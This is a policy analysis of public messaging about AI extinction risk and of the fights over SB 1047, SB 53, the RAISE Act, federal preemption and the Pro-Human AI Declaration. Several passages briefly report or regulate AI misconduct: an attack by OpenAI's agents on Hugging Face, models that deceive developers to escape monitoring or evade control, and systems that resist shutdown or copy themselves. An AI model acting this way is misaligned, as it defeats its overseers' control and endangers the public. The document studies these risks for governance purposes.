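| Existential risk | Lowest average | Worst or second worst in most groups; fourth of six at ages 18 to 24 |

Existential risk did badly in almost every demographic group, though Trippenbach and colleagues slightly overstate their own breakdown when they call it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". Adults under 25 ranked it above two other themes, and in some groups it came second to last.

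The middling result for weapons of mass destruction matters to anyone mainly concerned with catastrophe, because AI that helps someone build such a weapon is one of the gravest risks, and people found it more compelling than extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that tense international news raised the score. Even so, the severity of a danger does not seem to put people off.

Each theme had only three messages, so a single badly worded one can lower the theme's average a lot. If two messages score 0 and the third −0.30, the theme averages −0.10. The mental health theme would have averaged zero without one first-person message about a chatbot therapist, which scored very badly. The three extinction messages may also have included a badly worded one, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme generally mattered more than its framing.

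The larger limitation is that the scores are relative. Every question produces one best choice and one worst, so the scores of all 18 messages must add up to zero, and some will be negative even if every message would persuade most people to sign a petition. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a message about jobs would persuade 30 people in 100 to sign, and one about extinction 28. If nearly everyone finds jobs slightly more compelling, extinction will rank below jobs in almost every comparison, just as it would if it persuaded only two in 100. The ranking can help a campaign that must choose a single message, but it doesn't show that the extinction message fails to mobilise people.

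Participants also only judged messages and didn't have to act on them, and people may not know what would make them act. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that came top in the survey may therefore lead people to retrain rather than act politically.

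Seismic and Blue State, the agency where another of the paper's authors works, both run public campaigns, so both have an interest in the conclusion that AI policy needs public campaigns about everyday harms. The forced choices make it hard for this interest to bias the counting, but it could more easily have affected the wording of the messages.

### A trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, set out to measure action as well as opinion. In a funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, the Lab's director described a "mobilization gap" in which majorities tell pollsters they are concerned and want stronger regulation, but few join a campaign or demonstrate. The Lab planned to have people read about different harms, such as lost jobs, AI warfare, surveillance and extinction, and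 then see whether they would sign a petition or join a group.

The Lab ran the trial in Britain in March 2026, randomly assigning 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms. It registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports the scores on the Lab's index of willingness to act. Environmental harm scored highest, at 100, followed by job losses at 58 and harm to relationships at 38, while extinction scored lowest, at 14. By the end, over a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

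The forum post explains the order by saying that people act on harms that are specific, local, immediate and possible to fight. Residents know where a data centre will be built and which council will vote on it, but a superintelligence that might exist in 2030 gives them no such site or local vote to contest. This explanation is plausible, and it fits what the American focus groups said about jobs. But the trial compared whole subjects, which differ in many ways at once, so it can't isolate the effect of these qualities. Environmental harm, for example, is more local than extinction, but British people also have decades of experience campaigning on it.

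How much worse extinction did in practice depends on how index scores translate into action. Suppose the share of readers signing rose steadily with the score, from 24 per cent at 0 to 30 per cent at 100. Extinction's score of 14 would then mean nearly 25 per cent signing, about five percentage points below environmental harm. If a score of 100 meant 60 per cent signing, the gap would be 31 points. A campaign might accept the smaller loss in order to talk about the risk it cares about, but would be unlikely to accept the larger one.

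A small difference in signing rates would also be hard to detect. The Lab's proposal had eight versions of the experiment. If the Lab kept to that number, each version had about 430 participants. With roughly a quarter signing, a difference of less than about six percentage points between two groups could easily be chance.

Extinction came last in both the American and the British study, although they used different methods. This is the best evidence for Trippenbach and colleagues' view. The studies agree much less on which harm should replace extinction in campaigns. Environmental harm was not among the six American themes, and jobs, the top theme there, scored little more than half as high as the environment in Britain. Harm to relationships did poorly in the British trial, but the forum post argues that adding children to the message would change this, since 69 per cent of parents in Seismic's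 survey worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI.

People's concern about a harm is a poor guide to whether they will act on it. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports other findings by Social Change Lab, which identified autonomous weapons as the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) infer from this that AI warfare is also the issue most likely to prompt protest. That may be right, but jobs scored low even though people often mention them first when asked about AI, which is a reason not to assume it.

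The Lab has since separated attitudes, willingness and action more clearly in a trial on a different subject. In *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), about 3,500 British adults read either one of five arguments for protest rights or an unrelated text. All five arguments improved attitudes, and three made people more willing to act. Only the argument that gave examples of successful protests changed what people did, raising the share who clicked through to a petition or a tool for contacting their MP by two percentage points. The argument about companies using the courts against protesters improved attitudes most but did not increase clicks.

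If AI is similar, campaigners who warn of extinction may benefit more from giving people a reason to think their signature will achieve something than from switching to a different harm. No one seems to have tested this directly. Doing so would take a trial in which some readers learned only about the danger and others also learned about a past success, such as a treaty that limited a dangerous technology.

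Social Change Lab's founder worked with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and its funders include the Climate Emergency Fund. Random assignment and a registered plan protect well against bias, but readers may still want another group to replicate the finding that environmental harm mobilises people best.

### Telling people plainly

In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Gabriel Alfour argues that the warning about extinction has drawn no mass response because nobody has properly told most people about it, not because they have rejected it.

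ControlAI is a campaign group that speaks openly about extinction. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a team of three at the group persuaded over a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. This should have been very difficult if mentioning extinction reliably made people defensive.

Parliamentarians differ from typical members of the public, though. Their job includes considering remote national dangers, and in a meeting they can ask questions, which a participant reading a paragraph on a screen cannot do. They also risk little by giving public support, and the same post describes the British government's AI bill as stalled. The post argues that extinction is the wrong subject for mass campaigns, but it praises ControlAI's work and supports continuing it. On that view, the two approaches suit different audiences.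 A campaign can talk to a minister about loss of control and to voters about their children, as long as it accepts that voters may learn what it tells the minister.

There is some evidence that ordinary people respond when someone explains the danger. In a pilot study, Noah Wilson had people read a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52 per cent were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 per cent were moderately or much more in favour of federal regulation. These figures probably overstate the article's effect, because participants who have just read a worrying article may guess what the researcher hopes to hear. They also measure opinion, so they are compatible with Trippenbach and colleagues' claim about action.

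The British trial is harder for Alfour to explain. Its participants did read about extinction, and they were still less willing to act than those who read about anything else. He could answer that a single text from a stranger is a weak way to tell people about the risk. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, from the social-impact careers organisation 80,000 Hours, urges readers to tell friends and colleagues candidly what they fear, because people judge which views are reasonable by listening to those they trust. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly cite research going back to the 1940s which found that voters were swayed mainly by conversation with respected people in their own communities. Neither message test could measure this kind of influence, since both delivered their messages through a survey.

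Events in September 2026 provided a rough test outside the laboratory. A researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about loss of control, and another researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Opinium then polled British adults for LBC. *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that almost one in four had cut down on AI or stopped using it because of such warnings, as had around a third of those aged 18 to 34. Most of these people had reduced their use rather than stopped.

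This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply shut out talk of extinction. But people are unreliable about why they changed a habit, and they may understate how much they use AI. The warnings also came when, as Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* notes, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face had made loss of control seem less remote. Using a chatbot less is also a private act that puts no pressure on a legislature, and one person's subscription has little effect on a developer.

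### Concern, salience and action in the polls

How pollsters ask about extinction strongly affects the answers they get. In July 2023, YouGov read the 22-word extinction statement to 1,001 American voters, and 70 per cent agreed with it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). For Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), researchers asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years, without suggesting any. They estimated that 9 per cent of British adults would name AI, compared with 58 per cent for climate change, 42 per cent for nuclear and similar weapons, and 37 per cent for pandemics.

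The two polls come from different countries, but nationality is unlikely to explain most of the gap. People can agree with a statement a pollster reads out without having thought about it before, whereas they have to come up with an unprompted answer themselves. Alfour would expect the 9 per cent figure if few people had heard the warning, but the result would be the same if many had heard it and thought nuclear war more likely.

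Trends in concern are uncertain too. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Seismic for a fall in concern about loss of control from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, despite more talk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues, using the same survey, put it at around 60 per cent and describe it as steady. Because these accounts differ so much, the reported fall is only weak evidence that the warnings backfired, though a confirmed fall of that size would be strong evidence. The headline of YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* suggests that concern in Britain was rising by September 2026.

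AI has become more important to voters, though from a low starting point. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) reports that AI grew more in importance to American voters in 2025 than any other issue. 80,000 Hours judges that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. It thinks AI would have to become one of the country's top three priorities before the American government would stop a race to superintelligence.

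A campaign built on present harms would also be better received in some countries than in others. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* describes a survey of nearly 14,000 people by the pollster Mandate, in which 50 per cent of Americans and 46 per cent of Britons thought AI's effects on society were already negative. In the seven continental European countries the figure was 35 per cent, and in five of them more than four in ten people were neutral or didn't know. Both message tests took place in the two countries most inclined to think that AI is already doing harm, so the same messages may not do best in Poland or Italy, let alone in India.

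### What people want when they ask for regulation

The participants who signed Social Change Lab's petition called for AI regulation, which could mean almost anything. In the Opinium poll, 69 per cent of British adults wanted more regulation and 6 per cent wanted less. Asked about the most powerful systems, 37 per cent wanted a pause in development until stronger safeguards were in place, and 18 per cent wanted development to stop altogether. Measures aimed at frontier AI therefore have a good deal of support, but less than regulation in general.

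Much of the demand for AI regulation concerns work. In a King's College London survey, described in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, two-thirds of the public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. More than half of every group surveyed also supported a tax on companies that replace workers with AI, to pay for retraining. The 11-country survey from spring 2024 in Social Europe's article on voters and jobs found majorities in every country for an independent authority to oversee generative AI, from around 60 per cent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 per cent in Britain. Demand for strict rules on AI at work was highest when people were told that AI destroyed jobs without raising profits, and fell sharply when they were told that it also created new ones.

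If a campaign recruits people through fear of unemployment, a government could satisfy many of them with retraining and a promise of new jobs, without changing the race between developers. The dilution objection predicts this kind of policy substitution.

Trippenbach and colleagues warn that anger over suicides could lead only to age limits for chatbots. But they think it could also lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would help against graver risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy, though they call the comparison a heuristic rather than a prediction. They think the wider laws will come only if campaigners deliberately present each harm as a sign that AI needs governing as a whole.

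Britain's Online Safety Act has grown in this way, though not yet very far. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* traces it to the death of Molly Russell, a girl whom Instagram's algorithm had shown harmful content, and to her father's decision to speak publicly about it. The Act gave the regulator powers over platforms that went well beyond her case. In early 2026, after users of the chatbot Grok had made sexualised images of real people, the government announced that it would tighten the Act to cover AI chatbots and require platforms to remove abusive images within 48 hours, as The Contentious Politics of AI Network records. These additions protect children and people depicted in abusive images. Like the deepfake penalty in the two-developer game, they do not affect the race between developers, whereas a compulsory safety test before each release could slow it.

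## The fight over state AI laws in the United States

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill to make developers of the largest AI models assess the risks before releasing them. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. A developer would have had to write a safety plan before training such a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and submit to independent audits. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* gives the main examples, including mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon and damage of at least $500 million. Unlike a labelling rule for deepfakes, the bill would have penalised companies for racing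 ahead despite such risks.

Three organisations sponsored California's SB 1047: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 extinction statement; Encode Justice, a group founded by teenagers; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive non-profit that wanted a public computing cluster for researchers. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based largely on anonymous supporters' accounts, suggests that someone struck a deal to combine the non-profit's wish list with the safety groups'.

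The Verge reported that the Service Employees International Union and the screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom had just signed two laws restricting digital replicas of performers. In an open letter, performers thanked him for those laws and asked him to sign SB 1047 too, saying it would protect everyone. They kept campaigning for a law on severe risk after winning protection for themselves, which is some evidence against the fear that such allies leave once their own demands are met.

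Not all of the bill's supporters shared the safety groups' reasons, which made their alliance an incompletely theorized agreement. The policy writer Dean Ball noted that some of the actors dismissed catastrophic risk and supported the bill out of a general dislike of AI. The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that rules for only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Supporters blamed technology investors close to him.

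After the veto, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked whether people worried about extinction should join a popular front for one large bill that also covered unions' and actors' concerns, disinformation and AI ethics. Ball urged them not to, and suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller measures, such as transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. California later did roughly that, after Congress had come close to stopping states from regulating AI at all.

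### The moratorium and the offer to Blackburn

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill with a clause barring states from enforcing their own AI regulations for ten years. Overriding state laws with a federal law or order is called preemption. Congress often preempts state rules by replacing them with federal ones, but this moratorium included no replacement.

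Senate rules keep most non-budget matters out of such bills, so Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition for receiving federal money. States that regulated AI would at first have lost access to a $42 billion broadband fund, but a later version limited the loss to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Reason Foundation's *Next steps after the Senate rejected an AI regulation moratorium* describes the Senate's version as narrower than the House's. States could still have regulated malicious uses, such as deceptive political videos, but could not have restricted the development of advanced models. The ban therefore threatened laws like SB 1047 even before anyone negotiated exemptions.

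Supporters of the moratorium on enforcing state AI laws argued that 50 different sets of rules would hold American companies back against China. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* lists 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) adds the Teamsters union, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. Megan Garcia, who has sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, joined other bereaved parents in appealing to lawmakers. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator from Texas, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that her first thought was for a child-protection law that her legislature had just passed and could not replace for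 two years.

Safety groups campaigned too, but Mowshowitz (2025) observed in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that hardly anyone openly mentioned catastrophic risk. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene came closest among the politicians when she said it was dangerous to restrict states' power to regulate AI for ten years when nobody knew what AI would be able to do by then.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was particularly concerned about children's safety online and Nashville's musicians. Her state's ELVIS Act restricts AI imitations of an artist's voice. On Sunday 29 June she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and to exempt state laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, she also hoped that Cruz would advance her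 federal bill on children's safety online. If the exemptions had worked as she expected, states could have kept their laws protecting children and musicians, but would have lost the money if they enforced rules on frontier developers.

However, the exemptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a legal commentary published that same night, argued that this condition would probably defeat the exemptions' purpose. The ELVIS Act applies almost entirely to AI, so AI companies bear nearly all of its burden, and a court could well call that disproportionate. The clause listed several kinds of law, ending with common law, or judge-made law. Because a comma separated the condition from the list, Arnold and Bullock thought it applied to every item, not only the last. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz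 AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* viewed the deal more favourably, as simply naming more kinds of law that the moratorium would spare. On either reading, the moratorium would have blocked a state law written for frontier developers, since such a law was neither on the list nor a general law that happened to apply to AI.

By Monday more than 130 organisations had objected that child-safety laws written for algorithms burden AI systems by design. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* includes their statement and one from the West Coast dockworkers' union, whose members gained nothing from the exemptions. Blackburn abandoned the deal that night, saying it could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", Axios (2025) reported. She and the Democrat Maria Cantwell proposed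 removing the whole provision, and shortly after four on Tuesday morning the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1, with Cruz also voting for removal.

### Who moved the senators

The tally makes the coalition look far stronger than it was. Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst quoted by Mowshowitz, explained that Republican leaders arranged a near-unanimous vote once they knew they had lost, in order to reunite the party before the vote on the full bill. He called the real result very close. Republicans held 53 seats, and Democrats and allied independents held 47. Even if all 47 wanted the moratorium removed, they needed four Republicans, because a tied amendment fails. Just after Blackburn withdrew, a reporter counted three likely Republican votes. The conservative activist Mike Davis replied that there were more, and Leicht thinks the industry's allies in the White House had already stopped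 fighting. Either way, the outcome depended on a handful of senators.

The best evidence is about Blackburn. She complained about the wording, which Arnold and Bullock had criticised the night before, and Transformer reports that advocacy groups had sent their analysis to Senate leaders that Monday. Over the same 24 hours, Davis and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large podcast audience, told listeners to call their senators. Davis told The Verge that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts. The two men also urged Trump's team to stay silent and offered Blackburn support if she backed out. The legal argument and the calls reached her at about the same time, so their effects can't be separated. Much of the testimony also comes from people with an interest in taking the credit.

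There is much less evidence about other senators. Paxton wrote to both of her state's senators, but one of them, Cruz, fought for the moratorium until the last night. The governors' letter may have made it easier for Republicans to defect, but because the leaders arranged the final vote, we can't tell from it who would have defected.

Transformer gives much of the credit to Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for Law & AI, where Arnold and Bullock work, but thinks a moratorium covering only laws like SB 1047 would probably have passed. Blackburn's conduct supports that view, since she accepted the deal while she believed it protected children and artists. Many of the governors and state legislators objected to Washington overriding states at all, which is a reason for doubt. But Cruz needed only a few votes, and he said his deal would have "passed easily" if Blackburn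 had stayed. Frontier laws seem to have survived partly because the offer to their supporters' allies was badly drafted and lawyers who cared about those laws pointed this out in time.

The victory is also weak evidence that the same groups could pass a law together. Mowshowitz notes that just a few defectors can stop a bad bill, for any reasons they like, while people who want to pass a good one have to explain what it is for. Amba Kak, in the AI Now Institute's *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*, similarly thought the new coalition would find it harder to agree on what it wanted than on what it opposed.

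### A chatbot law and a frontier law

That autumn California enacted one law for each side of this coalition. Newsom signed SB 53, which regulates frontier developers, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December after weakening it.

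| | SB 243 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Operators of companion chatbots | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Large frontier developers |
| Safety plan | A published protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts | A published plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks | A published safety plan |
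| Reports to the state | Yearly, on referrals to crisis services | Within 15 days of a critical safety incident | Within 72 hours of an incident |
| Other duties | Remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine; keep sexual content from them | Report on each new model; protect whistleblowers | Differ between the passed and signed versions |
| Penalty | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $10 million, then $30 million, as passed; $1 million, then $3 million, as signed |

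SB 53 addresses loss of control directly. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, including one in which a model evades its developer's control. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. About every three months, the largest developers must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally.

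All three laws rely on published plans and reports to the state, but the tools for frontier regulation came from earlier work on frontier regulation rather than from child-safety law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Newsom set up a group of experts on frontier models after vetoing SB 1047, and SB 53 put the recommendations of their June 2025 report into law. Several parts of SB 53, such as the public computing cluster, had already appeared in SB 1047.

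The child-safety groups Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Parents Together Action registered their support for SB 53, as did SEIU California and the state's labour federation, alongside AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute. But the bill already had ample support in the state Senate, which had passed it 37–0. The obstacle was the governor, who in 2024 had vetoed a bill that unions, actors and young campaigners all supported.

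The bill itself had changed most. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models or require developers to be able to shut a model down. Late amendments removed independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the amended bill and praised it for relying on disclosure rather than SB 1047's technical mandates. These concessions explain Newsom's signature better than the breadth of the coalition does, although a second veto might have embarrassed him more with so many groups watching.

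The concessions also reduced what the law can do about the race between developers. For the smallest company that the full rules cover, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. A developer can build as fast as it likes if it publishes a plan and follows it. In its letter, Anthropic makes a more modest case for the law, arguing that without it competition could push companies to cut back their existing safety and disclosure programmes. If that is right, SB 53 prevents those cuts without slowing development.

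Child-safety advocates probably did more for SB 53 in Washington, where they helped to stop Blackburn's compromise, than in Sacramento. If the compromise had become law in July, California would have risked federal money by enforcing SB 53 in its first five years. The advocates did not set out to protect a frontier AI law, and SB 53 was weaker than the bill Newsom had vetoed.

New York shows the risk of relying on a law's champions to stay in office. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly, lost a congressional primary in June 2026. Illinois still followed California and New York with its own law that year.

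Utah's HB 286 combined child protection with rules for frontier AI. It would have made the largest developers publish a public safety plan and, if children were likely to use their chatbots, a child-protection plan. It would also have required incident reports and let whistleblowers sue. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote it, got it through a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Including child protection did not save the frontier rules. Fiefia still went on to unseat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary, with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

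### The British precedent

People who want to start from present harms cite Britain's Online Safety Act as evidence that a narrow cause can produce broad regulation. The Act grew out of the campaign after Molly Russell's death, and Parliament passed it in 2023. More than half a million people have since signed a petition to repeal it, but Parliament debated repeal and rejected it.

The Act can keep growing without new primary legislation, because Parliament let ministers add to its list of priority offences and let the regulator, Ofcom, extend its codes of practice. California's legislators removed a comparable power from SB 53. An earlier version would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered, but under the final text a state department can only recommend changes to the legislature. Campaigners who hope that a law on visible harms will later cover severe ones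 have reason to check who can widen it.

Even with those powers, the British Act has expanded only to cover similar harms, such as abusive images made by chatbots. The government's separate AI bill, a more natural place for rules on frontier developers, has stalled. The Act is good evidence that public concern for children can sustain and extend a law, but it gives little reason to hope that this concern will also lead to frontier regulation.

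### Preemption after the 99–1 vote

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025, this time through the annual defence bill. They failed after opposition from across the political spectrum, as Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* recounts. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order instead. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. In it, Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave child-safety laws alone.

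Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. By late November 2026 no court had ruled on the theory behind the order, but pressure can lead states to change their laws even without a ruling. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. Butler's group complained that the new version was built around notices and dropped important safety and testing requirements.

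Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It offered a different bargain from Cruz's, with federal audits of the leading developers twice a year in return for a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. This bargain could also have split the coalition, but by giving people worried about severe risk a reason to abandon everyone else's state laws. Leicht had earlier recommended that safety advocates make a deal broadly like this with the industry's allies.

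Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions, consumer groups and House Democrats objected to the draft. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) was also dissatisfied and thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Soon afterwards, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the proposed freeze on state laws.

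Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It explicitly keeps state laws that protect minors. The table compares it with other proposals.

| Proposal | State laws on frontier developers | State laws protecting children |
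|---|---|---|
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Suspended for five years in states that took the money | Exempt unless they burdened AI disproportionately |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Exposed to federal lawsuits and loss of funds | Exempt from the federal law it called for |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new duties on transparency, audits or incident reports | Kept |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Kept where stronger than the federal law | Kept |

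The first three proposals all treat child-safety laws more gently than frontier laws, as the dilution objection would predict. Politicians have learned that child-safety laws are the most politically dangerous state laws to attack. But leaving frontier rules to the federal government is not necessarily a defeat for people who fear catastrophe. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia himself would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and have the federal government deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A strong national law would bind developers wherever they were based in the country, but a weak one could lock in requirements below those California already has.

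Anthropic supported SB 53 alongside unions and parents' groups, but it preferred a national law. In its letter to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company wrote that frontier safety would ideally be handled federally rather than through a patchwork of state rules, but that AI would keep advancing before Washington reached agreement. A coalition that includes a developer could therefore support a state law together but disagree about whether a federal law should replace it.

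Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms, and on 19 November Trahan outlined a revision of the FRONTIER Act that would set minimum federal standards and let states keep more protective laws. Neither child-safety groups nor people worried about severe risk would have to give up their state laws to get a federal one. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The technology industry wants a single national standard, and the revision would leave much of the variation between states in place. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate and would ordinarily need 60 votes to end a filibuster, so Trahan's supporters must win over at least four Republican senators and then persuade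 President Trump to sign.

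## The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Six months after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, the Future of Life Institute gathered unions, churches, parents and activists from left and right, a similar mix to the moratorium's opponents. The institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause, asked them to agree on what they wanted. Amba Kak had expected the moratorium's opponents to find this difficult.

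### The meeting in New Orleans

About 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans on 26–28 January 2026, at the invitation of Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that none of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. They included progressives who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president and commentators from Donald Trump's movement. The attendance list is still private, but the conference edition of the institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has entries for people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. It also has one for Megan Garcia, who had campaigned against the moratorium after her son's suicide.

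The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen this was deliberate, because she had seen companies' size and money make their view dominate other meetings. The institute had included the industry in 2017, when it drew up 23 principles for AI research at a conference in Asilomar, California. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all endorsed them and now run rival AI developers. That history is a good reason to leave companies out, but it is also a reason to doubt how much a list of principles can achieve, since endorsing one didn't stop the three from racing each other.

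Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder, opened the meeting by talking about superintelligence, according to Richardson's *Keep the Future Human*. Richardson wrote the account for the G20 Interfaith Forum, whose association signed the declaration. Aguirre argued that companies had stopped treating AI as a tool and had entered a "race to replace" people. He warned that a superintelligence able to improve itself would tend to absorb power rather than distribute it. Later sessions turned to jobs, privacy and chatbots that imitate intimacy. The union officials and pastors therefore heard the argument about loss of control before they agreed to anything.

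The participants agreed quickly. Of the 90 people present, 94 per cent approved even the least popular item. But Tegmark had chosen the guests, and the institute had held earlier workshops to prepare for the meeting, so the figure is weak evidence of how the members of these unions and churches would vote.

Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not attend but helped with the drafting. She told Nguyen that her union alone could put only so much pressure on lawmakers over child safety. She thought those lawmakers would become nervous if other unions, religious organisations and some political opponents joined in.

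### What the 33 principles would do

The institute released the final text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on 4 March. It groups 33 principles under five headings, which cover human control of AI, concentrated power, threats to family life and childhood, personal liberty, and the accountability of AI companies. Dawn's news report gives 34, probably because a draft printed one principle twice. The principles fall into three groups according to how they bear on loss of control.

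| Bearing on loss of control | Number | What the principles cover |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 7 | Human control (two principles), superintelligence, off-switches, dangerous designs, independent oversight of highly autonomous systems, and keeping humanity's future options open |
| Indirect | 6 | Honesty about capabilities, developers' liability, criminal penalties for executives, safety standards, companies' influence over their own rules, and finding out why a system failed |
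| Little or none | 20 | Monopolies, shared prosperity, children's development, addictive chatbots, labels on AI-generated content, personal data, religious liberty and others |

Some of the sorting is a matter of judgement. For example, one principle requires democratic support for decisions about how AI transforms work and civic life, and another reader might count it as relevant to control.

Three of the seven direct principles are too general to bind anyone. No company would admit to opposing the idea that humanity must remain in control. The other four would bind a frontier developer if a legislature enacted them:

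- **Superintelligence.** Nobody may develop it until there is "broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably", along with "strong public buy-in".
- **Off-switches.** Operators must be able to shut down a powerful system promptly. California's SB 1047 would have required something similar, and SB 53 does not.
- **Dangerous designs.** Developers may not build systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.
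- **Independent oversight.** Highly autonomous systems that are not obviously controllable need a review before development, by a body with the power to forbid them. SB 53 gives no regulator that power.

In the two-developer game, the ban and the review would penalise racing itself. An off-switch might save lives in an emergency, but a developer could install one and still build just as fast. The rule on designs could slow developers a little or a lot, depending on what counts as autonomous self-improvement. In New Orleans, Aguirre pointed out that Anthropic's Claude could already write and improve its own code, so a strict reading of the rule would affect how developers work today.

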